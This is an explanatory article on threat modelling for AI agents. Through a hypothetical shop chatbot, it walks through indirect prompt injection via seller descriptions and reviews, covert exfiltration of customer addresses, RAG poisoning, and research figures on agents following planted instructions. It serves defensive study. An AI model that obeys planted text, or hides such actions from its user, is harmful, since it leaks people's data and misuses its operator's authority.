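# Threat modelling for AI agents: external users, compromised data sources and indirect prompt injection

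## What is a threat model, and why does an AI agent need its own?

A threat model describes what a system's owner wants to protect, from whom, what that attacker can reach and know, and which dangers the owner leaves out of scope. Security engineers used threat models long before language models existed. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any software that the model can run by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to search a database, make a card payment or send an email. Agents need their own threat models because an attacker can steer an agent without breaking into anything, sometimes by placing only a few sentences where the agent will later read them.

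### One conversation, step by step

An online shop might use an agent to run its customer service chat. The agent reads reviews, the help desk's knowledge base and a product catalogue in which outside sellers write their own descriptions. It can also look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back.

Before the customer typed anything, the shop's developers had written a system prompt, a text that gives the model its job and its rules, such as which orders qualify for a refund. A program around the model, called the scaffolding, joins the system prompt, a description of each tool and the customer's message into one text and passes it to the model. The model cannot look anything up by itself, so it produces a request to call the order lookup with her order number. The scaffolding runs the lookup, adds the tool output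 (date, price, delivery address) to the end of the text, and passes the whole text to the model again. Next the model requests a search of the knowledge base for the rule on damaged goods, then perhaps the catalogue page for the kettle, then the refund. When it has nothing more to request, it writes a reply to the customer.

All of this sits in one context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can use in a single call, including its output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that the prompt grows with the conversation and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. By the time the shop's model requests the refund, its context contains text from at least four sources: the developers, the customer, the help desk and a seller.

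Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the next action, $f$ the model, $p$ the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ the list of earlier actions with the observation that each one returned, and $M_t$ the memory, which in their scheme includes the system prompt. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Nothing to the right of the bar records who wrote which words. Siu and colleagues add that information separately, through an idealised function that maps every input to its source, and they concede that real systems only approximate it.

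### The parts of a threat model

The written practice goes back to the 1990s. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* counts Ed Amoroso's 1994 attack trees among the better known early attempts to give it structure. At Microsoft, Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products* (1999) gave product teams six kinds of threat to look for, from impersonating a user to gaining privileges, under the acronym STRIDE. It also distinguished three terms that people tend to mix up. A threat is any possible event that would harm the system, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. In the shop, the threat might be a refund to a stranger's account, and the vulnerability a refund tool that accepts any account number the model writes. The attack would be text that gets the model to write the wrong number.

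Research on machine learning later adopted the idea. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask everyone who proposes a defence to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise the defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. "Our service agent is secure" has this defect. The shop could dismiss any failure as something it never promised to prevent, and anyone with the administrator's password could easily refute the claim. The claim "a seller who can edit only his own product pages cannot make the agent send a refund to his account" is worth writing down because one experiment could prove it wrong.

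A threat model starts with what to protect, which for the shop is more than money. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers' objectives into disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity, compromising privacy, and enabling misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. For the shop, wrong refunds violate integrity, leaked addresses compromise privacy, and a chat that stops answering has lost availability.

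A threat model also specifies the attacker's access, particularly the foothold, which is the one place where the attacker can write something that the agent will read. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a security benchmark for agents on supercomputers, limits the attacker to influencing content that the agent reads, executes or receives in normal operation. The paper rightly explains that an attack that already assumes unauthorised administrator access demonstrates an ordinary access-control failure. For example, if someone steals a shop manager's password and rewrites the refund policy, the weakness is in the shop's password security rather than in its agent.

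Kerckhoffs' principle is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows it and gives the attacker the prompt templates and the format of every tool. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep some secrets, such as a cryptographic key, provided that the defender can easily replace them and nobody can extract them by querying the system. The shop's system prompt probably doesn't qualify. NIST reports that for certain models a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts in some tests, so the shop should assume that its attackers have read the prompt.

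The attacker's goal should be concrete enough to check, such as a particular unauthorised tool call. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds persistence, meaning whether an attack is a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions. Finally, the owner should state which threats the model excludes. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for constraining agents, excludes network attacks that alter content on its way to the agent. Such exclusions are legitimate if someone gives a reason for them. Kohnfelder and Garg accepted that teams might leave some denial-of-service threats unaddressed, but wanted them to identify and justify each case.

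### Where the shop's trust boundaries run

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that supply trusted input from those that supply untrusted input. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes how engineers there drew these boundaries as dotted lines on data flow diagrams, wherever the two sides operate at different privilege levels. The shop agent's trust boundaries are roughly as follows.

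| What the agent reads or does | Who is behind it | How far the shop can trust it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool descriptions | The shop's developers | Fully |
| Chat messages | The customer | As requests about that customer's own orders |
| Catalogue descriptions | Outside sellers | As information about a product, never as orders |
| Reviews | Anyone with an account | As opinion, never as orders |
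| Knowledge base | Help-desk staff | Fully, while only staff can edit it |
| Order records | The shop's systems, plus a delivery note that the customer types | Fully, except for the note |
| Refunds and emails | The model requests them, the shop's software carries them out | Only after a check |

Some of these trust boundaries fall within a single tool output. For example, one catalogue lookup can return, in the same block of text, a price the shop has verified and an unchecked description written by a seller.

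Published threat models differ on which parties to trust. *ATrust* (2026), another proposed defence, assumes that the user, the agent's provider and third-party services are all benign. Its attacker can only plant text on third-party platforms, for instance by emailing the user. These assumptions suit a personal assistant working for its owner, but not the shop, whose customers are external users, people who talk to the agent from outside the organisation that runs it. *Agent-Sentry* also trusts the user but treats tools that connect to third-party services as potentially compromised.

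*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) puts the model outside the trust boundary. The tools and the surrounding software stay inside, and that software treats whatever the model produces as a proposal to check. This seems the safer choice for an agent that can pay out money, because the model's request for a refund may be based on any sentence in its context window, including the least trustworthy one.

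### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted to GPT-3 for translation could override the instruction to translate it. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the database executes part of that input. Programs can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

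At that stage the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone else puts instructions into content that an application is likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection. They showed, among other things, that text on a web page could affect the Bing chatbot when it read the page, even if the text was invisible to the person viewing it.

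In the shop, a direct prompt injection is a customer writing chat messages meant to make the agent break the shop's rules, for example by refunding an order long past the return date. An indirect one might come from a seller who plants instructions in a product description. When an honest customer asks whether the kettle suits an induction hob, the agent fetches the description, follows the instructions and emails the customer's address to the seller. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as a change in the user's role from attacker to victim. A customer can mount both kinds of attack. If she hides instructions in a review to hijack other people's conversations with the agent, the injection is indirect, even though she could have used the chat herself.

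Retrieved content can contain legitimate instructions, such as a knowledge-base article that tells the agent to request a photo of the damage. Siu and colleagues therefore count something as indirect injection only if the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This is a better test than checking whether the document contains a command, but it conflicts with one of their own examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They count this as a violation because only the user may choose the card, yet their combined formula permits any action that serves the task, and paying for the ingredients does. The shop would have the same problem if a customer asked for a refund and a planted text supplied the account number. The test would flag this only if it were applied to the refund to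 that account, rather than to the refund in general.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers named the underlying mistake the "confused deputy" problem well before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

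A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for their ends. In Hardy's example, a user got a compiler to write to a file that the user had no right to touch. The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the system and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using.

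The shop agent fits the description closely. The shop gives it the power to issue refunds, but it decides when to use that power based on whatever text is in its context window. When a planted description sets off a refund, the payment system receives a well-formed request from the shop's own software. Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that by default all of them control which tools an agent may call, but none checks whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, is authorised.

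Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an authenticated user who gets the agent to fetch something the user has no right to see, such as colleagues' salaries. Hardy's sense also covers planted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not distinguish between data and instructions. Hardy could repair his system by making the compiler present the right authority for each file, but nobody can yet repair a language model that way, so the software around it has to control what authority it uses.

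### Attack success rate and utility

Tests of agents often measure attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. Suppose the shop tests three versions of its agent on 100 attack attempts and 200 ordinary customer requests (invented figures).

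| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Tasks completed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Follows whatever it reads | 60 of 100 | 60% | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Cautious | 6 of 100 | 6% | 170 of 200 | 85% |

The version that refuses everything has the lowest attack success rate, but it is useless. The choice between the other two depends on how much harm an attack does. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, then over a million conversations the cautious version prevents 54 more successful attacks than the other, but it also fails about 50,000 more honest customers. That is well worth it if each attack exposes the customer database, but not if the shop only loses a kettle each time.

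A single conversation can raise both rates. *Agent-Sentry* notes that an attacker may add an unwanted action alongside the intended task. If the customer gets a correct answer about the hob but the agent also sends her address to the seller, the conversation counts as both a completed task and a successful attack.

The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. Mellafe Zuvic counts any attempt by the model to make an unauthorised call, whether or not the call goes through. In one payment test, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini each attempted the forbidden payout in 10 of 10 trials, and a checking program outside the model blocked every attempt. The success rate in that test is 100% if attempts count and 0% if only completed payouts count.

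The attack success rate also depends on what is counted. If the shop tests 20 planted reviews in five conversations each, and ten of the reviews work exactly once, the rate is 10% per conversation and 50% per review. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, similarly warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model. Rates measured under different threat models cannot be compared directly.

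## How is an attacker profile chosen?

A threat model usually has to cover several kinds of attacker, each with a profile that describes their access, knowledge and goal. To draw up these profiles, the operator (the organisation that runs the agent, here the shop) can list every place where someone else can write text that the agent will read, and ask for each one who can write there, what they know and what they want.

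### Listing who can write

Most of the shop's list comes directly from its trust boundaries, because customers, sellers, reviewers and help-desk staff can all write text that the agent reads. Suppose the shop has since added a parcel-tracking tool written by a courier company, a memory where the agent keeps notes from past conversations, and a link to a manufacturer's own agent that answers warranty questions. Each adds text to the context window. The courier's tool description is there in every conversation, including those that have nothing to do with parcels.

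*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists boundaries that are easy to forget, such as the one between a registry and a developer. A registry is a public catalogue of tools and skills that developers download. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that shows an agent how to do a job. If the shop downloads a skill, the skill's author and whoever runs the registry can both write text that the agent will read.

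*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) calls the people on such a list "untrusted-but-admitted". The owner does not personally trust them, but their content reaches the agent through a channel the owner has switched on. The shop's profiles might look like this.

| Profile | Where they write | What they probably know | What they might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| External user (a customer) | Chat, delivery note | The exact request, because they make it, and the agent's replies | A refund the rules forbid, or another customer's data |
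| Outside author of retrieved content (a seller or reviewer) | Product descriptions, reviews | What shoppers tend to ask about the product | Customers' addresses, or bad advice about a rival's kettle |
| Maker of a tool or skill (the courier) | Tool description, tool output | How and when the agent calls the tool | More customer data than the job needs |
| Another user who shares memory | Earlier chats from which the agent keeps notes | How the agent treats their own account | A false rule that the agent applies to later customers |
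| Another agent (the manufacturer's), or whoever controls it | Messages to the shop's agent | The warranty case under discussion | Refunds that the shop pays instead of the manufacturer |
| Insider (a help-desk employee) | Knowledge base, perhaps the system prompt | The refund rules and who checks what | Refunds for friends, or damage to the shop |

Each row in the table is a role, and one person can have several. For example, a seller can open the chat as a customer, and a customer can type instructions into her delivery note, which the agent later reads as part of an order record. The person in the role may also be innocent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) groups malicious users with legitimate users whose login details someone has stolen, and counts an agent as adversarial if it is compromised or merely misconfigured.

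Even an honest customer can deliver an attack through the chat. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) label the user's direct input as trusted, but warn that someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text. For example, a customer might paste in an email supposedly from the courier and ask what it means. The attacker is then the email's author, not the customer who sent the message. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) cite a finding from Anthropic that training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. The chat therefore needs two attacker profiles, one for a dishonest customer and one for an outsider whose text an honest customer pastes in.

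The insider is probably the easiest profile to overlook, because the shop has already marked the knowledge base as trusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compares two emails with the same malicious instruction, one from outside the organisation and one from a colleague. If a system trusts internal senders, a defence that restricts only untrusted sources will restrict the first email but not the second. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, lists malicious insiders and tampering with the agent's own system prompt among its threats. The shop can reasonably leave out an employee who rewrites the payment software, since that attack doesn't need an agent, but not one who adds a line to a refund article. The second employee uses only the editing rights the shop gave him and relies on the agent to pay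 out the money.

### Three published schemes

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, the July 2026 paper on supercomputers, sorts attackers by foothold. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* has five classes:

- C1 can write to a scientific file that the agent will read, such as a simulation log.
- C2 can influence the output around the job scheduler, the program that shares out the computer's time.
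- C3 controls a tool's description or its output.
- C4 can write to storage that several users share.
- C5 controls or hijacks another agent.

The benchmark planned around these classes, TaskBound, was still in development when the paper appeared, so they come without success rates.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and extend with other people's plugins. It defines three attacker profiles, each combining a kind of access with a typical method. An external content attacker works only through content such as web pages and files. A supply chain attacker distributes malicious plugins or compromises the places that host them. A malicious tenant is an authorised user of a shared installation who tries to get into other users' memory or run commands on the system. The paper assumes that the model's weights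 and the computer the agent runs on can be trusted, and it excludes network-level denial of service and social engineering outside the agent.

Siu and colleagues derive the attacker's capabilities from the inputs in their formula for an agent's next action. An attacker can write the prompt $p$, plant text in the observations inside $Tr_{t-1}$, or poison the memory $M_t$. The goals are to breach confidentiality, breach integrity, or persist by leaving something in memory that affects later sessions. They also draw a graph $G = (S, R)$, where $S$ is the set of all sources of information and an edge $(s_1, s_2)$ in $R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. A goal can be written precisely as an edge that the attacker lacks. In the shop, a seller has an edge to his own product page but none to customers' addresses. The agent has edges to both, so the seller tries to reach the addresses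 through the agent.

The table matches the three schemes to the shop's profiles.

| Shop's profile | *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* | Deng and colleagues | Siu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| External user | None, since the user is honest by assumption | Malicious tenant, in part | Writes the prompt |
| Outside author | C1, C2 | External content attacker | Plants text in observations |
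| Maker of a tool or skill | C3 | Supply chain attacker | Only through what a tool returns |
| User who shares memory | C4, roughly | Malicious tenant | Poisons memory |
| Another agent | C5 | No profile of its own | No capability of its own |
| Insider | None | None | None |

The gaps mostly make sense for the systems the lists cover. A researcher who starts an agent on a supercomputer under his own account has no reason to attack it, and an agent with one owner has no staff. A shop that copied either list would have no profile for dishonest employees, and the supercomputer list would also leave out dishonest customers. Footholds still seem the best starting point for the shop, because it can look up who has permission to edit a page but has to guess what people want. They are not enough to design a test, though, because a seller and a reviewer both write text that the agent retrieves, but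 the seller may want addresses while the reviewer may only want to ruin a competitor's sales.

### What the attacker knows

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* separates an attacker's knowledge of the model from their knowledge of the situation. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate how a small change to the text would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access, or query access, can only send text and read what comes back. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. If the shop rents its model from an AI company, its attackers will normally have query access at most.

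Query access also varies. The attacker in Damianakis and Psounis sees neither the weights nor the system prompt, but learns after every attempt whether the attack worked, and can read the agent's tool calls and their results. A customer of the shop sees only the replies in her own chat. A seller cannot see how his text affects other people's conversations, but he can pose as a customer, ask about his own kettle and revise the description until the agent misbehaves. Someone who attacks a stranger's email assistant cannot test the attack this way unless he can set up a copy of the assistant.

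Knowledge of the situation concerns the user's request. In the single-task case, the attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and writes the planted text $x$ for that one case:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} P\big(y \mid C(c, x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the output the attacker wants, $c$ is everything else in the context, including the user's request, and $C$ inserts $x$ where the attacker can write, for example in a product description. In the task-universal case, the attacker knows only the kind of request to expect. He collects $k$ plausible situations and looks for one text that does well across all of them:

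$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(y_i \mid C(c_i, x)\big)$$

The customer with the delivery note is in the single-task case because she also types the request. The seller has to write one description for everyone who asks about the kettle. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, assumes an attacker in the seller's position, on the grounds that a realistic attacker plants one text and cannot adapt it to each user.

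Researchers also disagree about how much the attacker knows of the defence. *AttriGuard* (2026), a proposed defence, considers a "realistic attacker" with no knowledge of the defence and an "adaptive attacker" with complete knowledge of the agent and its defences. *AutoDojo* falls between these. Its attacker knows from published research which broad types of defence exist, but not which one the agent uses. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the full design, including any deployed defence, and lacks only control over the model's weights and the software that enforces the rules.

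The assumption that an attacker has full knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues support it because nobody can count on keeping a defence's algorithm secret, and because a defence that withstands an informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, while the reverse does not hold. For some agents the assumption is true. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies open-source agents, so its attacker knows the source code, default file locations and tool names.

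Kerckhoffs' principle allows small secrets. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, assumes that the attacker knows the detector's code and thresholds but not the operator's canary tokens, which are strings planted in a text to reveal a leak if they appear elsewhere. A shop can replace a leaked canary token in seconds. The principle covers only the system, so it gives no reason to assume that the seller knows what the next customer will ask. A threat model has to specify that separately.

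### Worst-case or realistic attackers

The dispute over how capable an attacker to assume predates AI agents and began with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning model err, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier mislabels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences shared roughly the same rules. The attacker received a random image and could change it only by a small, mathematically limited amount. The researchers could not find a compelling example of a real product whose attackers would face that limit.

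In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker often used to motivate research papers, who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. They point out that he could knock the sign over instead, which needs no expertise and always works. The shop should likewise ask whether its external user has an easier option than prompt injection. A customer who wants money she isn't owed can claim that the kettle arrived cracked. She has reason to try prompt injection only if it gets her something a lie would not, such as a refund on an order from three years ago or another customer's address.

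Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest defence for images of handwritten digits, which had survived every attack that kept to its limit on how much each pixel could change. They ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, and the defended model misclassified every image. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also worked, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, neither attack breaks the defence, because a defence should be judged only against the threat model it states. That standard is fair to the people who built the defence, but it doesn't help anyone who installed it expecting protection from real attackers.

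Carlini and colleagues concede that the standard rules match real threats poorly. They defend them as a minimum because a model that fails against this limited attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing proves little. They also argue that worst-case testing finds failures that ordinary testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner did so in an earlier paper only to show how weak some defences were, and they regret not making that explicit.

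Ian Goodfellow was an author of both papers. In a passage of the first that gives his own view, he argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. The paper illustrates this with a defended image classifier that is better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. The general rule is easy to derive. If a defence costs $c$ in accuracy when nobody attacks and gains $g$ when somebody does, it pays once the share of attacks exceeds

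$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

At 7.1%, the gain under attack is about thirteen times the loss. This comparison weighs every error equally, which the shop could not do, because a leaked address and an unanswered question are not equally bad.

The same disagreement appears in research on agents. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, objects to earlier work that let the attacker modify the agent's surroundings at will, because this overstates what attackers can do. Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar complaint in older work on machine learning security, that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a single real attacker who did. On the other side, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) gives the attacker the weights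 and the complete prompt. It calls access to the complete prompt "often unrealistic", but keeps the assumption because it represents the strongest possible attack.

Modelling the strongest attacker gives an upper bound, because a stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, and an agent that resists the strongest resists them all. This logic is sound, but an experiment tests only the best attack the researchers found, which may be much weaker than the best that exists. Gilmer and colleagues call one symptom of this "hardness inversion", where a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found something similar with agents, when a method that used the model's weights did worse than one that only sent queries. Damianakis and Psounis call their threat model "deliberately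 permissive", since the attacker knows the user's task and gets hundreds of attempts. They chose it to find out whether any technique still works on a model that resists the standard ones, and they say that their numbers neither estimate real-world risk nor bound what attackers outside their scope could achieve.

A realistic attacker profile can help the shop judge how likely an attack is, but the people who decide what counts as realistic are often the people whose defence is being tested. In *AttriGuard*, the realistic attacker has no knowledge of the defence. In *AutoDojo*, it is anyone who can post content and pay for time on a leading model, which allows a good deal of automated trial and error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential study of broken image defences, argues that a realistic threat model should grant the attacker more, including at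 least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. A threat model that calls its attacker realistic should therefore give evidence, such as a record of which attacks have been tried and by whom.

The shop can take something from each side by treating access and knowledge separately. It can check and change access, for instance by looking up who may edit the catalogue and removing old accounts, so it should describe access realistically. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an automated search for weaknesses in agents, does this by letting an attacker who publishes content edit only one channel while the user's task stays fixed. Knowledge is harder to control, because employees leave, prompts leak, and the shop cannot revoke what people have learned. It should therefore assume that attackers know the system and the defence. A worst-case test does not measure how often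 they will attack. The rate of one attack in 10,000 conversations in the earlier example would have to come from the shop's own records, which contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

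## How does text in a document or tool result take control of an agent?

A seller who wants customers' addresses cannot call the shop's email tool himself. He can only edit his product description, and that text must get through several stages before an email goes out. The attack fails if the text is stopped at any stage.

### From a product description to a stolen address

The seller first has to place the text. His own product page is the easiest spot because the shop already lets him write there. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that a record the service provider controls can carry the attack, so no one has to compromise another source. Customers who write reviews have a similar route. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews and support tickets among the legitimate channels that feed a chatbot's knowledge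 base, and notes that human reviewers may be unable to see the instructions in them. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) adds that even text that gets past a human reviewer has no effect unless the system retrieves it.

When an honest customer then asks about the induction hob, the planted lines enter the model's context with the rest of the description. If the model acts on those lines, it next outputs a request for the email tool to send the customer's address to the seller.

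Whether the model acts on injected instructions depends partly on what they ask for. Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker must also get round the model's safety training to make it do something it normally refuses, but may not need to if the model would do the task anyway. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in four simulated workplaces, which succeeded on average 54% of the time in banking, 36% in a chat workspace, 17% in travel booking and 11% in office work. They suggest that the attackers' goals in banking and chat looked more like ordinary user requests. The shop agent probably resembles the banking agent, since sending emails and paying refunds is its normal work.

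Any check on the model's request has to happen before the shop's software carries it out. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a security design for coding agents, likewise rejects software that only observes tool calls. If the email tool accepts any recipient, the address leaves the shop. Some attacks don't need a tool call. For example, a description could get the agent to tell customers that a rival's kettle is unsafe.

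The customer still gets her answer about the hob, and the agent's reply need not mention the email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack succeeded only if the agent's reply didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a shopping assistant read existing product reviews, one of which contained the planted text. One judge checked that the agent had made the harmful tool call, and another checked that its reply showed no sign of the attack.

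An agent that follows planted instructions can still complete the user's task, which leaves the user little reason to suspect an attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into an isolated computer. The agents had 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs or writing documentation, and the researchers planted 56 attacks in what the agents would read. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, and a judge model found that it had followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of them, so it must have done both in at least a fifth of the runs.

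### The chance of success as a product

The chance that one conversation ends in the attacker's goal is a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{fetched}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{followed})$$

Here "fetched" means that the planted text reaches the model, "followed" means that the model tries to carry out the text's instructions, and "effect" means that the attempt achieves the attacker's goal. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about kettles. The agent fetches the poisoned description in 40% of the conversations, the model follows it in 10% of those, and half of its attempts succeed. Then 400 conversations contain the planted text, the model follows it in 40, and the seller receives 20 addresses. The table shows how three defences would change these results. All the numbers are invented.

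| Defence | Fetched | Followed, given fetched | Effect, given followed | Successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20 |
| A filter removes three quarters of poisoned descriptions before the model reads them | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Training, or markers around sellers' text, halves the chance that the model follows it | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| The software sends email only to the address on the order, with rare failures | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

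Even with the last defence, there is about a one in three chance that at least one attack succeeds in 1,000 independent conversations, since $1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{1000} \approx 0.33$. A seller whose description stays online gets that many attempts without any more work.

Chen and colleagues found a similar order among real defences. They used AgentDojo, the benchmark that contains the four simulated workplaces, with its standard attack texts and a DeepSeek model. The attack succeeded in 32.9% of cases without a defence. Marking tool outputs with delimiters reduced this to 15.3%, and repeating the user's task after each tool call reduced it to 12.7%. Both work on the second factor, because the model still reads the planted text but is less likely to follow it. A detector that looks for injections in the text reduced success to 3.3%, mostly through the first factor. A filter that keeps untrusted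 content from deciding which tools the agent can call reduced it to 0.4% through the third factor. The benchmark puts the planted text where the agent is supposed to look, so the first factor is close to 1 before any defence. The rates are therefore mostly the product of the other two factors, and they are weak evidence about an attacker who still has to get a text retrieved.

Experiments seldom measure the third factor separately, but INFUSE allows a rough estimate because it scores each run twice. A judge model reads the log and decides whether the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and a program checks for concrete traces, such as a changed credential. The judge found 8,573 compromised runs, and the program found traces in 5,206 of them, or 61%. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 of the cases where the two scores disagreed and mostly found agents that had adopted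 the attacker's goal or started on it without producing the expected result. The estimate is rough because it mixes runs with and without defences, and because the judge missed 24 of 60 compromises that human annotators identified in a separate sample.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, assume an "honest but vulnerable" agent, one that will sometimes follow planted text, and try to stop the resulting call. Their program, AttnLocate, finds the passage behind a tool call by using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. It then checks whether whoever supplied that passage has the authority to cause the call. It caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. In the shop's 1,000 conversations, with one tool call in each, it would catch about 37 of the 40 hijacked calls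 and wrongly stop about 64 of the other 960. It needs access to the model's internals, which the shop would not have if it rented its model from an AI company.

The factors can also depend on one another. An attacker who packs a description with words that customers search for raises the first factor, but may make the text less likely to influence the model, which would lower the second.

### Getting a planted text retrieved

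When a customer asks about a particular kettle, the agent looks up that product and retrieves the seller's text with the page. The text doesn't have to outrank other documents, so the first factor is close to 1. If she asks which kettle is best for hard water, the agent has to search the catalogue, the reviews or the knowledge base.

Many systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does the same with the query $q$ and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

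$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(d) \rVert}$$

where $E(d)$ is the vector of document $d$. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The system returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores, often five, and adds them to the model's context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the five best genuine texts about hard water score 0.84, 0.81, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 (invented figures), a planted text has to score above 0.76 to get in.

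Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the planted text is among the $k$ documents the system retrieves. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to the answer the attacker wants. They tested the attack on 100 factual questions, using a database of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia and Google's PaLM 2, a model that is now several generations old. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts in the database, and the system read the five texts closest to the question.

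| What each planted text contained | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| A passage supporting the wrong answer | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

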